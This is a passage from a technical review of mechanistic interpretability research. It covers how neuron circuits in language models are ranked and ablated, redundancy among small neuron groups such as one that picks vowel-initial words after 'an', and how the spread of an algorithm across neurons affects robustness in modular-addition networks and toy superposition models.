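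Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimates from attribution patching and relevance patching with the exact effects from activation patching on 100 indirect-object prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The components that an estimator ranks highest can therefore be barely more important than random ones. These correlations were for whole MLP outputs, so those for single neurons could be different.

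Relevance patching did no better than one version of ordinary attribution patching when Arora and colleagues tested it on a benchmark for finding circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1. Both had an average error of 0.08. For neurons in the agreement task, they compared relevance patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Relevance patching found smaller circuits with better faithfulness and completeness. It kept this advantage when they ranked neurons without paired sentences and when they replaced mean ablation with zero ablation.

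### Narrow tasks and varied ones

A better ranking method can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because Li and Subramani also used relevance patching and still found a median reuse of 4.5%. The difference in tasks probably matters more. Subject-verb agreement depends on one property of one noun, and Arora and colleagues built a separate circuit for each sentence template. The science questions vary in wording and draw on different facts. Li and Subramani found higher reuse for the colour questions and the logical expressions, which have a fixed format and very few possible answers.

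Even small changes to a task can alter the circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several variants of each of four simple tasks and checked whether the circuit for one variant was also faithful on another. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

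One of their tasks lists objects in boxes and then asks what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The model evidently handles the two kinds of question in at least partly different ways, even though a researcher would normally put them in the same dataset.

Some neurons also recur when the same arithmetic is presented in different formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama-3-8B the same calculations written as equations, Python code and word problems. They ranked neurons in the second half of the model separately for each format and kept those on all three lists. The lists shared the largest fraction of their neurons when they contained about 50 to 100 per layer. Replacing the shared neurons'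 activations with mean values quickly reduced the model's score for the correct answer, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues also found calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. This shows that the shared neurons carry the answer in every format, but it is weaker evidence that they calculate the answer, because some of them are in the last layers, where the answer is already present.

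Both of these studies rank neurons by combining scores over many examples, so neither shows that each example uses the whole set. Some of the 200 agreement neurons could matter for certain nouns and others for different nouns. Rai and colleagues showed that such a mixture can go unnoticed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit they derived from equal numbers of additions and box questions had a faithfulness of 0.92 on additions and 0.70 on box questions. The circuit derived from additions alone scored −0.17 on box questions, so the two tasks rely on largely different parts of the model.

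Li and Subramani's rule counts how many examples a neuron matters in. A neuron that is decisive in 30% of the examples and irrelevant in the rest can't enter a task set at P = 50%, although it could rank high if its importance were averaged across examples. Their method is better for detecting variation between examples, but averaging is more likely to capture all the neurons that an ablation has to remove.

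The measures of damage also differ. Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 4 and would be zero with no neurons active. A completeness of 0.1 then leaves a difference of 0.4, so the model still prefers the right verb. The agreement circuit could therefore account for nearly all of the logit difference even if the model still usually chose the right form after the circuit was removed.

Li and Subramani counted an answer as correct only if it was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. An ablation that makes the model begin its reply with some other word would count as a complete loss of accuracy, even if the model still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

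### Telling a spread-out computation from a poor ranking

Variation between example sets could be real or noise from the attribution method. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separated the two in GPT-2 small by computing the exact effect of each connection between components on each prompt. The standard deviation of these effects across prompts was often about half their mean, so part of the variation is real. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If neurons behave similarly, some of the variation that Li and Subramani observed comes from the estimates.

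Méloux and colleagues tested circuit stability by resampling the examples and repeating the search 100 times for each of several models and tasks. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The researchers tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Better estimators can reduce this instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes one that produced circuits at least as stable as those from integrated gradients, and about equally faithful. It also found that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and a better estimator won't remove that variation.

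Ablations can then separate the remaining explanations. If removing the top 200 neurons from a second, different ranking does much more damage than removing the first ranking's top 200, the first ranking was poor. If removing each example's own neurons destroys the answer but removing the same number from a pooled list does not, the computation changes from one example to the next. If the computation is spread over many neurons, exact patching should find no neuron with a large effect, and faithfulness should rise slowly as the circuit grows, whichever method ranks the neurons.

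Neurons are redundant when a small set has high faithfulness and completeness also stays high. This means that the set is enough to produce the answer, and so are the neurons outside it. Accuracy after a single ablation isn't enough to identify redundancy, because it measures only what the remaining neurons can do.

Naganna and colleagues made exact patching feasible by using attribution patching to choose 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then ranking only those by their exact effects. This corrects the order of the candidates, but it can't recover an important neuron that attribution patching left out.

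## Six neurons that choose the word after "an"

Redundancy is easiest to establish in a group of neurons small enough to test in every combination. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found such a group in Llama-3.1-8B. Its six neurons make the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel, such as "apple" rather than "banana" after "She ate an". The model needs the group as a whole, but removing any one neuron hardly changes its predictions.

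### Finding groups without choosing a task

Han and colleagues, like Li and Subramani, chose their tasks first and then looked for the neurons involved. Shilov and colleagues instead ran ten million prompts through the model, grouped neurons that repeatedly mattered for the same predictions, and then asked what each group did. They call this method neuron community discovery.

They scored each neuron at the last position of the prompt:

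score = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activation and p(ŷ) is the probability of the model's most likely token. The score estimates how much the log-probability of that token would change if h were set to zero. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that lowers the token's probability can score as high as one that raises it.

The next step is a graph in which links connect neurons that often score highly on the same prompts. An algorithm called Leiden then divides the graph into groups, using a measure that Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, introduced as the constant Potts model. In essence, the algorithm looks for the division with the highest value of

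quality = sum of (wᵢⱼ − γ) over all pairs of neurons i and j in the same group

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between two neurons and γ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Adding a neuron to a group of five changes the total by the strength of its five links minus 5γ, so the addition pays only if the average link is stronger than γ. A higher threshold gives smaller and more tightly linked groups. Shilov and colleagues pooled the groups from six thresholds.

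A link in the graph shows only that two neurons tend to matter together. To find out whether a group causes a prediction, Shilov and colleagues set neurons to zero in the layers they were testing and used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities differed from the intact model's. A group must pass three tests in the same layers.

| Test | Neurons set to zero | Required KL divergence |
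|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the group and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the intact model gave one token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.7 would mean that the token's probability had fallen to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 would mean that it had fallen to about 82%.

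The layer necessity test excludes groups that merely offset other neurons in the same layers. Removing such a group would disrupt the prediction, but removing its layers entirely would not, because that would also remove the neurons it offsets.

### Removing the six neurons or keeping only them

Setting the six neurons to zero gives a median KL divergence of 4.99. If the model had been certain of a token, a divergence of that size would mean the token's probability fell from 100% to about 0.7%.

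The six neurons are in six different layers, each with 14,336 neurons. Shilov and colleagues switched off 86,006 neurons in those layers, leaving on only the six and the four always-on neurons, and the median divergence was 0.053. When they switched off the six as well, it rose to 3.15.

That is less than the 4.99 from removing the six alone. This may be because some of the other neurons in these layers favour words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

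The prediction fails when only the six neurons are turned off, even though every other neuron in the model is still active. The rest of the model therefore can't replace the group, so any redundancy must be among the six themselves.

### All 64 combinations

Shilov and colleagues tested all 2⁶ = 64 subsets of the six neurons, including the full set and the empty one, on 100 prompts for which the group had passed the necessity and sufficiency tests. They first switched off all the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones, and then varied which of the six stayed active. The switched-off neurons therefore couldn't make up for a missing member of the group.

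The table gives the mean KL divergence from the intact model for some of the subsets. L14:11888 is neuron 11888 in layer 14.

| Members still active | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| All except L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 only | 0.07 |
| L5:3846 and L12:14182 only | About 0.2 |
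| L14:11888 only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Keeping only L14:11888 reduces the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Keeping L5:3846 as well makes the prediction almost the same as with all six neurons. L14:11888 is still replaceable, since removing it alone from the full group has almost no effect, and L5:3846 and L12:14182 on their own can match the full group's prediction fairly closely.

Performance depends more on which of the six neurons remain than on how many. The pair L5:3846 and L12:14182 performs better alone than the four neurons left after removing L14:11888 and L5:3846, and much better than the three left after also removing L12:14182. Removing four neurons can therefore have a much smaller effect than removing three.

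Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally to the same outcome and can partly replace one another. Later layers could also help, since they remain active and may adjust when a neuron is removed. But removing L14:11888 cannot change the activations of L5:3846 and L12:14182, which are in earlier layers. Their contributions are already in the residual stream when layer 14 runs.

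### Why removing neurons one at a time misses the group

Removing any one of the six neurons raises the divergence by no more than about 0.02, allowing for rounding, so the six individual effects add up to 0.12 at most. Removing all six together raises it by 4.50. The individual effects therefore total less than 3% of the group's effect, and a researcher who tested the neurons only one at a time would probably discard all six as unimportant.

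The order of the test greatly changes the measured effect of even a single neuron. Removing L14:11888 while the rest of the group is intact changes almost nothing, but restoring it alone after the whole group has been removed eliminates 86% of the damage.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain this difference with logic gates. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, so removing a single input has no effect. When all the inputs are disabled, restoring any one brings the output back, so restoring them one at a time identifies each of them. An AND gate needs all its inputs, so removing any one breaks the output, and restoring only one when all are disabled has no effect. Chen and colleagues therefore combine both kinds of test. They also describe an ADDER gate, in which each input contributes a separate amount and either kind of test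 can find it.

The "an" group resembles an OR gate, but it could also be an ADDER whose total is larger than necessary. Take an invented model with two neurons that each add 5 to the log-odds of a vowel word over a consonant word. Without them the log-odds are −3. The model then behaves as follows:

| Active neurons | Log-odds | Probability of a vowel word | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
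| Both | 7 | 99.9% | 0 |
| One | 2 | 88.1% | 0.12 |
| None | −3 | 4.7% | 3.04 |

The two neurons' contributions add up, and neither neuron changes its output when the other is removed. Removing both still does about 25 times as much damage as removing one, because the first removal mostly reduces a surplus. KL divergence alone can't distinguish this from a true OR gate. Measuring the raw scores of words that start with vowels and words that start with consonants, for all 64 subsets of the six neurons, would help.

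In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) made that kind of measurement on a different task, answering questions that need two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This often made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

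The neurons' effects on the difference between the two raw scores were nearly additive. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. But in 17 of the 28 cases where removing the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. Such pairs appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original lead was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact split deserves little weight. The direction still makes sense, because many different subsets can overturn a small lead.

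These experiments replaced activations with ones that favor another answer, so they measure how many neurons can change a prediction rather than how many can be removed before the prediction fails. But they show that interchangeable subsets of neurons can arise when neurons contribute almost independently.

Scores computed in the intact model can also miss backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that such scores can be identical for an irrelevant component and for a backup that acts only after another component fails. In their main example, removing a group of attention heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone. For the "an" group the ratio is above 30, although the two studies use different measures of damage.

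Gradients in the intact model still led Shilov and colleagues to the "an" group. Neurons don't need large absolute scores to be found this way. In a smaller run with one million prompts, they kept the top five neurons in each layer, so a neuron had to outscore only the others in its own layer. The six "an" neurons are all in different layers, so they would not compete with one another under that rule.

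Removing a single neuron can also be uninformative because the effect is too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed neurons from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the change in its loss on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, smaller than the change of about 0.0001 caused by disturbances on the scale of rounding errors. Importance scores computed from two halves of the data had a rank correlation of only 0.06 for single neurons, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100.

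Mishra concludes that neurons' importance becomes measurable only in groups of about 100 or more, yet the six "an" neurons have a very large effect. These results are compatible because Mishra averaged over every token of long solutions, where most neurons presumably matter little, while the six neurons were tested only on the kind of prediction they control.

Mishra also found that for 90% of the groups of 100 neurons, the group's effect and the sum of its members' individual effects had opposite signs, and attributed this to cancellation between neurons. This evidence is weaker because each neuron's effect was too small to measure, so the sum of 100 such effects could be largely measurement error.

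### A copying group that depends on one neuron

Shilov and colleagues also found a group of seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, that helps the model repeat a name or term from earlier in the prompt. They tested all 128 subsets in the same way. With all seven active, the mean KL divergence was 0.05. Removing L23:6134 alone raised it to 7.37. If the model had been certain of the word to copy, a divergence that large would mean the word's probability had fallen to about 0.06%.

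The other six neurons together can't replace L23:6134, so testing neurons one at a time would identify it immediately. If an ablation study didn't remove it, copying might remain intact, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the group is redundant. The two groups are about the same size and both passed the same tests, so a group's size and its importance as a whole are poor predictors of how it will respond to partial damage.

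### How common such groups are

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of up to 128 neurons on about 8.9 million prompts that they hadn't used to build the graph. On 10.3% of these prompts, at least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% when the same group had to pass in at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve. When groups were limited to 16 neurons, the share with a group that passed in at least one layer was 6.7%.

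These percentages include prompts that are only partly explained. A prompt counts toward the 10.3% even if a group accounts for the MLP contribution of just one of the model's 32 layers.

As a random baseline, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, so every group kept its size and layers. In the run with one million prompts, the real groups covered 9.94% of the 852,263 test prompts and the shuffled groups covered 2.91%. Having thousands of groups raises the baseline, because a prompt counts as covered if any one of them passes. The ten best shuffled groups covered less than 0.2%.

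The ranking method had a large effect on coverage in the same run. Groups built from activation size alone covered 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, no better than the shuffled groups, and those built from gradients alone covered 6.3%. Even the combined score misses neurons. Feucht and colleagues had earlier identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that take part in addition, and only 17 of them were among the layer's 40 highest-scoring neurons. Shilov and colleagues say that 10.3% is not an upper limit, because their method can overlook groups.

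Grammar may be unusually well suited to small groups of neurons. Shilov and colleagues had a language model label 5,281 of the groups by function. Grammar accounted for 2.9% of the groups but 15.3% of the prompts explained. Retrieval and computation accounted for 3.7% of the groups and 2.9% of the prompts. The labels may contain errors, but the low figure for retrieval fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts usually depend on many neurons.

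All of these tests used zero ablation, which can do damage unrelated to the prompt. For example, Yavuz found that zeroing 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced the correct answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question.

Replacing the six neurons' values with values from prompts that end in "a" would show whether the neurons carry information that distinguishes "an" from "a" or only supply something the model needs after both. Values from other prompts that end in "an" would be a poor test, because the next word in all of those prompts should also start with a vowel sound.

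Shilov and colleagues also scored and ablated neurons only at the last token of the prompt. This is probably a minor limitation for the "an" group, because the last token is "an". It matters more for copying, where the word to be repeated comes earlier in the prompt and neurons at that position may help to encode it, so the seven-neuron group could be only the final part of a larger mechanism.

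## The same algorithm spread over few or many neurons

Shilov and colleagues could test all 64 combinations of the six "an" neurons, but hundreds of neurons form far too many combinations to test. In a small network, researchers can instead control how evenly the algorithm is spread over the neurons and compare the effects of deleting some of them. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks that learn the same algorithm for the same task. In one version, the algorithm is as concentrated in a layer of 256 neurons as if 154 of them contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing. In the other, the equivalent number is 254. The more evenly spread network keeps more accuracy after random deletions and after deletions that start with the most important neurons, but less when the deletions start with the least important ones.

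### Addition on a circle

The task is addition modulo 31, in which the numbers run from 0 to 30 and then start again at 0, so 20 + 15 = 4. Sager and colleagues trained each network on 60% of the 961 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and gives a score to each of the 31 possible answers. With ordinary training, it gets all the training pairs right within about 100 passes through the data but needs 1,250 to 1,500 passes to get 95% of the test pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

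By then the network treats numbers as angles on a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/31. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and the step from 30 back to 0 needs no special treatment because 31 steps always make a whole number of turns. The score for a candidate answer c is roughly

score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/31) over the frequencies k that the network uses

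Every cosine equals 1 when c is the correct sum and is smaller for any other answer, so the correct answer gets the highest total.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out what each neuron contributes to the output of a simpler network with one hidden layer. Each neuron has one frequency and one phase, which is a shift of its wave along the circle. Its output combines a signal that peaks at the correct answer with unwanted terms that depend on the phase. If the neurons' phases are evenly spread, the signals add up and most of the unwanted terms cancel. Deleting neurons therefore weakens the signal and disturbs the cancellation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in a similar network with random phases, the probability of getting the right sum approaches 1 as neurons are added.

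### Credit equalization

Training changes each weight according to the gradient of the loss. Sager and colleagues call the size of the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights its credit. Ordinary training gives some neurons much more credit than others. Credit equalization moves each neuron's credit towards the layer's average before the weights change:

new gradient = (gradient / its size) × [(1 − β) × its size + β × average size]

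At β = 0 nothing changes, and at β = 1 every neuron gets the same credit. Two neurons with credits of 4 and 1 would each get 2.5 at β = 1, or 3.25 and 1.75 at β = 0.5. The direction of each gradient stays the same.

Credit equalization spreads the work because of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The networks use Adam, a standard method for turning gradients into weight changes, and the pull is added to the gradient before Adam rescales the total. A neuron with little credit therefore still gets a step of normal size, but the step mostly shrinks its weights. To test this explanation, Sager and colleagues equalized the gradients while scaling the decay to keep each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay the same, and the work remained concentrated. When they changed only the decay, the work spread out as it does under credit equalization.

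In the ordinary network, about 84 of the 256 neurons end up nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the layer's average. With full equalization, no neurons end up nearly unused, and test accuracy is slightly lower, at 97.6% instead of 99.8%.

Both networks appear to use the circle algorithm. When Sager and colleagues fitted the cosine formula to either network's scores on the training pairs, the formula alone gave the right answer for every test pair. However, it explains only 57% of the variation in the ordinary network's scores and 42% in the equalized network's. The equalized network also relies on more frequencies. When only the eight strongest of the 15 possible frequencies are left in each network's input weights, the equalized network gets 86% of the test pairs right, compared with 97% for the ordinary network.

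Sager and colleagues also switched equalization on after an ordinary network had learned the task. Within 300 passes, the outgoing weights were almost evenly spread, and test accuracy stayed above 98%. A network's accuracy before ablation therefore does not indicate how many neurons produce it.

### The effective neuron count

For neurons with contributions c₁ to cₙ, none of them negative, the effective neuron count is

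N = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²)

Four neurons that contribute 1 each have an effective count of 16/4 = 4. If one of them contributes 3 and the others 1 each, the count is 36/12 = 3. If only one neuron contributes, the count is 1. The count measures how evenly neurons contribute, not whether they can replace one another, as the six "an" neurons partly can through redundant voting. It can also be lower than the number of active neurons. In the ordinary network, about 172 neurons are above the threshold for "nearly unused", but the effective count is 154 because their contributions are unequal.

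The counts of 154 and 254 are based on the size of each neuron's outgoing weights. This is an indirect measure of a neuron's contribution, because a neuron with large outgoing weights has little effect if its activation is usually small. Sager and colleagues therefore also removed each neuron in turn and measured the average change in the correct answer's score. By that measure the counts are about 108 and 205, so both networks rely on fewer neurons than their weights suggest, though the difference between the networks is still large.

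### Why a higher count should help against random deletion

Suppose that the correct answer's score is simply the sum of the neurons' contributions, and that each neuron is deleted independently with probability q. Let bⱼ be 1 if neuron j survives and 0 if it doesn't. The remaining score is

Y = b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + bₙcₙ

Each bⱼ has a mean of 1 − q and a variance of q(1 − q). Because the deletions are independent, the variances add:

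mean of Y = (1 − q) × (c₁ + … + cₙ)

variance of Y = q(1 − q) × (c₁² + … + cₙ²)

Dividing the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) by the mean gives the relative fluctuation, which is the typical size of the random variation compared with the average remaining score:

relative fluctuation = √( q / ((1 − q) × N) )

With q = 0.2, the fraction q/(1 − q) is 0.25, so the relative fluctuation is 0.5/√N.

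| Effective neuron count | Relative fluctuation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 25% |
| 154 | 4.0% |
| 254 | 3.1% |

The average score falls by 20% in all three cases, but the result depends more on which neurons are deleted when there are only a few. With four neurons that contribute equally, there is a 41% chance that all of them survive and an 18% chance that the score falls by at least half. With 154 or 254, almost every random deletion lowers the score by close to 20%.

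The formula assumes that contributions add up, that none is negative, that deletions are independent, and that the surviving neurons contribute the same as before. The trained networks don't fully meet these conditions. A second nonlinear layer follows the deleted neurons, and the unwanted terms that He and colleagues describe can be negative. The formula also covers only the correct answer's score, while accuracy depends on whether that score stays above the others. If deletion lowers every score by 20%, the ranking stays the same and so does accuracy. The formula therefore suggests which network should be more robust, but it can't predict how much accuracy either will lose.

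### Deleting the most important neurons first

Sager and colleagues deleted neurons from the first hidden layer by setting their outgoing weights to zero, without retraining the network. They deleted neurons in random order, in order of largest outgoing weights (norm-ranked), or greedily, each time choosing the neuron whose removal lowered test accuracy the most. For random and norm-ranked deletion, they report the deletion tolerance, the average test accuracy as the deleted share rises from 0 to 80%. For greedy deletion, they report how many neurons they could remove before accuracy fell below 50%.

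| Deletion order | Measure | Concentrated network | Distributed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Deletion tolerance | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Largest outgoing weights first | Deletion tolerance | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Greedy, most harmful first | Neurons removed | 23 | 61 |

The distributed network does better in all three tests. Its advantage is smallest under random deletion, where many of the neurons removed from the concentrated network were nearly unused. Under greedy deletion, the concentrated network fails after losing 9% of the layer, and the distributed one fails after losing 24%.

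To separate the effect of the spread from the effect of how training produced it, Sager and colleagues trained more networks with ordinary gradients but forced the outgoing weights to be nearly equal. These networks had the same random-deletion tolerance as equalized networks, 0.777 in that experiment. But the effective count is a poor predictor of tolerance across different kinds of network. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's input to a standard range, gave a count of only about 207 but a tolerance of 0.805.

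### Deleting the least important neurons first

The advantage reverses when engineers remove the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first, as they do to make a network smaller. The concentrated network keeps at least 90% test accuracy until 62% of its neurons are gone, and the distributed network only until 20% are. Removing the nearly unused third of the concentrated network barely lowers its accuracy. The distributed network has no such neurons, and its outgoing weights are so similar in size that they are a poor guide to importance. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights first hurts its accuracy slightly more than removing neurons at random.

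Part of the gap comes from the distributed network's lower starting accuracy, so it can lose less accuracy before it falls below 90%. But the gap is also large in networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, where both versions start at 99.8%. Just before accuracy fell below 95%, the concentrated network had 143 neurons left on average and the distributed one had 1,692.

Removing neurons in a better order narrows the difference between the two networks. At each step, Sager and colleagues removed the neuron whose absence did the least harm on the training pairs. In the 256-neuron layer, they could remove 191 neurons from the concentrated network and 160 from the distributed one before test accuracy fell below 90%. Yet removing just 61 neurons chosen differently makes the distributed network get most of the test pairs wrong. The number of neurons removed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing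 the removal order, which also matters in much larger models for code and mathematics.

An even spread also doesn't mean that a network needs most of its neurons. When Sager and colleagues replaced Adam with AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, the effective count rose to about 238. Yet careful pruning to 95% accuracy left 77 neurons, close to the 70 left in a concentrated network. Networks can sometimes lose whole groups of neurons too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that deleting either of two four-neuron clusters from a modular-addition network had little effect on accuracy.

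The nearly unused neurons contribute almost nothing to addition and become useful only if training continues, so they are spare capacity rather than backups. Sager and colleagues retrained the concentrated network on subtraction, which took 652 passes with these neurons and 1,204 without them. An ablation test involves no retraining, so neurons like these can't account for the accuracy that remains afterward.

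### Generalization and reliance on single units

Older experiments support the idea that a good network shouldn't depend on any one unit. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues trained image classifiers on either correct labels or randomly shuffled ones, which a network can learn only by memorizing. When they removed units in random order, the memorizing networks lost accuracy much faster. They suggest that memorization uses more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network needs.

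The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same design and training images, the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the deletion curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. These are correlations, and they have exceptions. The modular-addition network that tolerates deletion better has slightly lower test accuracy.

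Morcos and colleagues also tested dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step. Networks trained this way lost little accuracy until the share of units deleted reached the share switched off in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on correct ones. The researchers propose that a memorizing network can copy information into just enough units to withstand the dropout used in training. If so, the redundancy has a limit, and an experiment that deletes a smaller share of units would not reveal that limit.

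A single network can contain both memorizing and generalizing neurons. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) examined modular-addition networks that had learned some deliberately wrong answers. Removing neurons one after another, starting with those that had the least regular wave patterns, gradually erased the memorized wrong answers, while accuracy on test pairs stayed high. Someone who measured only test accuracy would have concluded that the removed neurons did nothing.

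Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, raised a similar objection to judging units by overall accuracy. They took a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and removed one unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. A network can therefore rely heavily on a unit for a few kinds of input even when removing that unit barely changes overall accuracy.

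*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that deleting a neuron from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn the way it did, because the neuron was present during training. Researchers can test this by changing the training itself, as Sager and colleagues did.

### From modular addition to language models

Sager and colleagues ran one test on a language model, which had 30 million parameters and was trained on short children's stories. They adjusted the weight decay of each MLP neuron in proportion to its gradient. This adjustment had the same effect as equalization in the addition networks. The table gives the share of nearly unused neurons and the tolerance to random deletion.

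| Training method | Nearly unused MLP neurons | Random-deletion tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary decay | 23.9% | 0.422 |
| Adam, decay adjusted for each neuron | 1.3% | 0.489 |
| AdamW | 0.9% | 0.487 |

As in the addition networks, equalizing the gradients without changing each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay didn't help, and 30.7% of the MLP neurons ended up nearly unused. The cause of unused neurons therefore seems to carry over to a small language model, as does some of the extra tolerance. But nobody knows which algorithms this model uses, so the test can't show that the same computation has spread over more neurons. It also didn't include targeted deletion, where the addition networks differed most. AdamW, which is common in language-model training, already leaves hardly any neurons unused, so the concentrated network may be a poor model of how large language models work.

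Some large models do have unused neurons. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) looked for them in two open models trained with Muon, a newer alternative to the Adam optimizer. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 1% of the MLP neurons were effectively dead, mostly in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer were effectively dead. Nearly all of these neurons were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so they don't appear to be neurons that respond to only one of these kinds of text. Dewulf and colleagues call this check preliminary, partly because they could examine only the finished models and not their training.

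Dead neurons could distort a matched random control. If 28% of a layer's neurons are dead, ablating 100 at random removes only 72 working ones on average, while a targeted ablation probably removes few dead ones. The targeted neurons would then look more specialized than they are, unless the researcher draws the control only from working neurons.

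## Features that share neurons in small models trained to compress

Sager and colleagues gave their networks more neurons than the task needed. Language models probably have too few, because text has far more properties worth tracking than a model has neurons. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and superposition is the best-known explanation for such neurons. Superposition also suggests how a model might stay accurate after an ablation, since deleting a neuron that many features share could weaken all of them without erasing any.

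Small models trained to compress their inputs are useful for checking this because researchers define the features and can calculate what each neuron contributes to each one.

### Five features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a long list of feature values into a few neurons and then rebuild the list. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. For an input x, the network computes

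h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The vector h holds the neurons' activations, x′ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrix W and the constants b, one per feature, to minimize the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction in the space of neuron activations that represents feature i.

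Before the constant and the ReLU, the readout for feature i is

wᵢ·h = |wᵢ|²xᵢ + sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over all other features j

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from other active features. Interference disappears if all the feature directions are at right angles to each other, but with two neurons, only two directions can be.

In one experiment, the network had two neurons for five features of unequal importance. When every feature was always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, interference from an extra feature always adds more error than storing that feature removes, so the best network stores no more features than it has neurons.

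### Why rare features can share

The effect of sparsity is easiest to calculate for two equally important features and one neuron. The network can reserve the neuron for one feature and output the other's average value every time. Or it can give the features opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Then ReLU(h) returns x₁ exactly and ReLU(−h) returns x₂ exactly, provided that only one of them is active. If both are active, they partly cancel. When each feature is active with probability p, the expected squared errors are

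reserved neuron: p/3 − p²/4

shared neuron: p²/3

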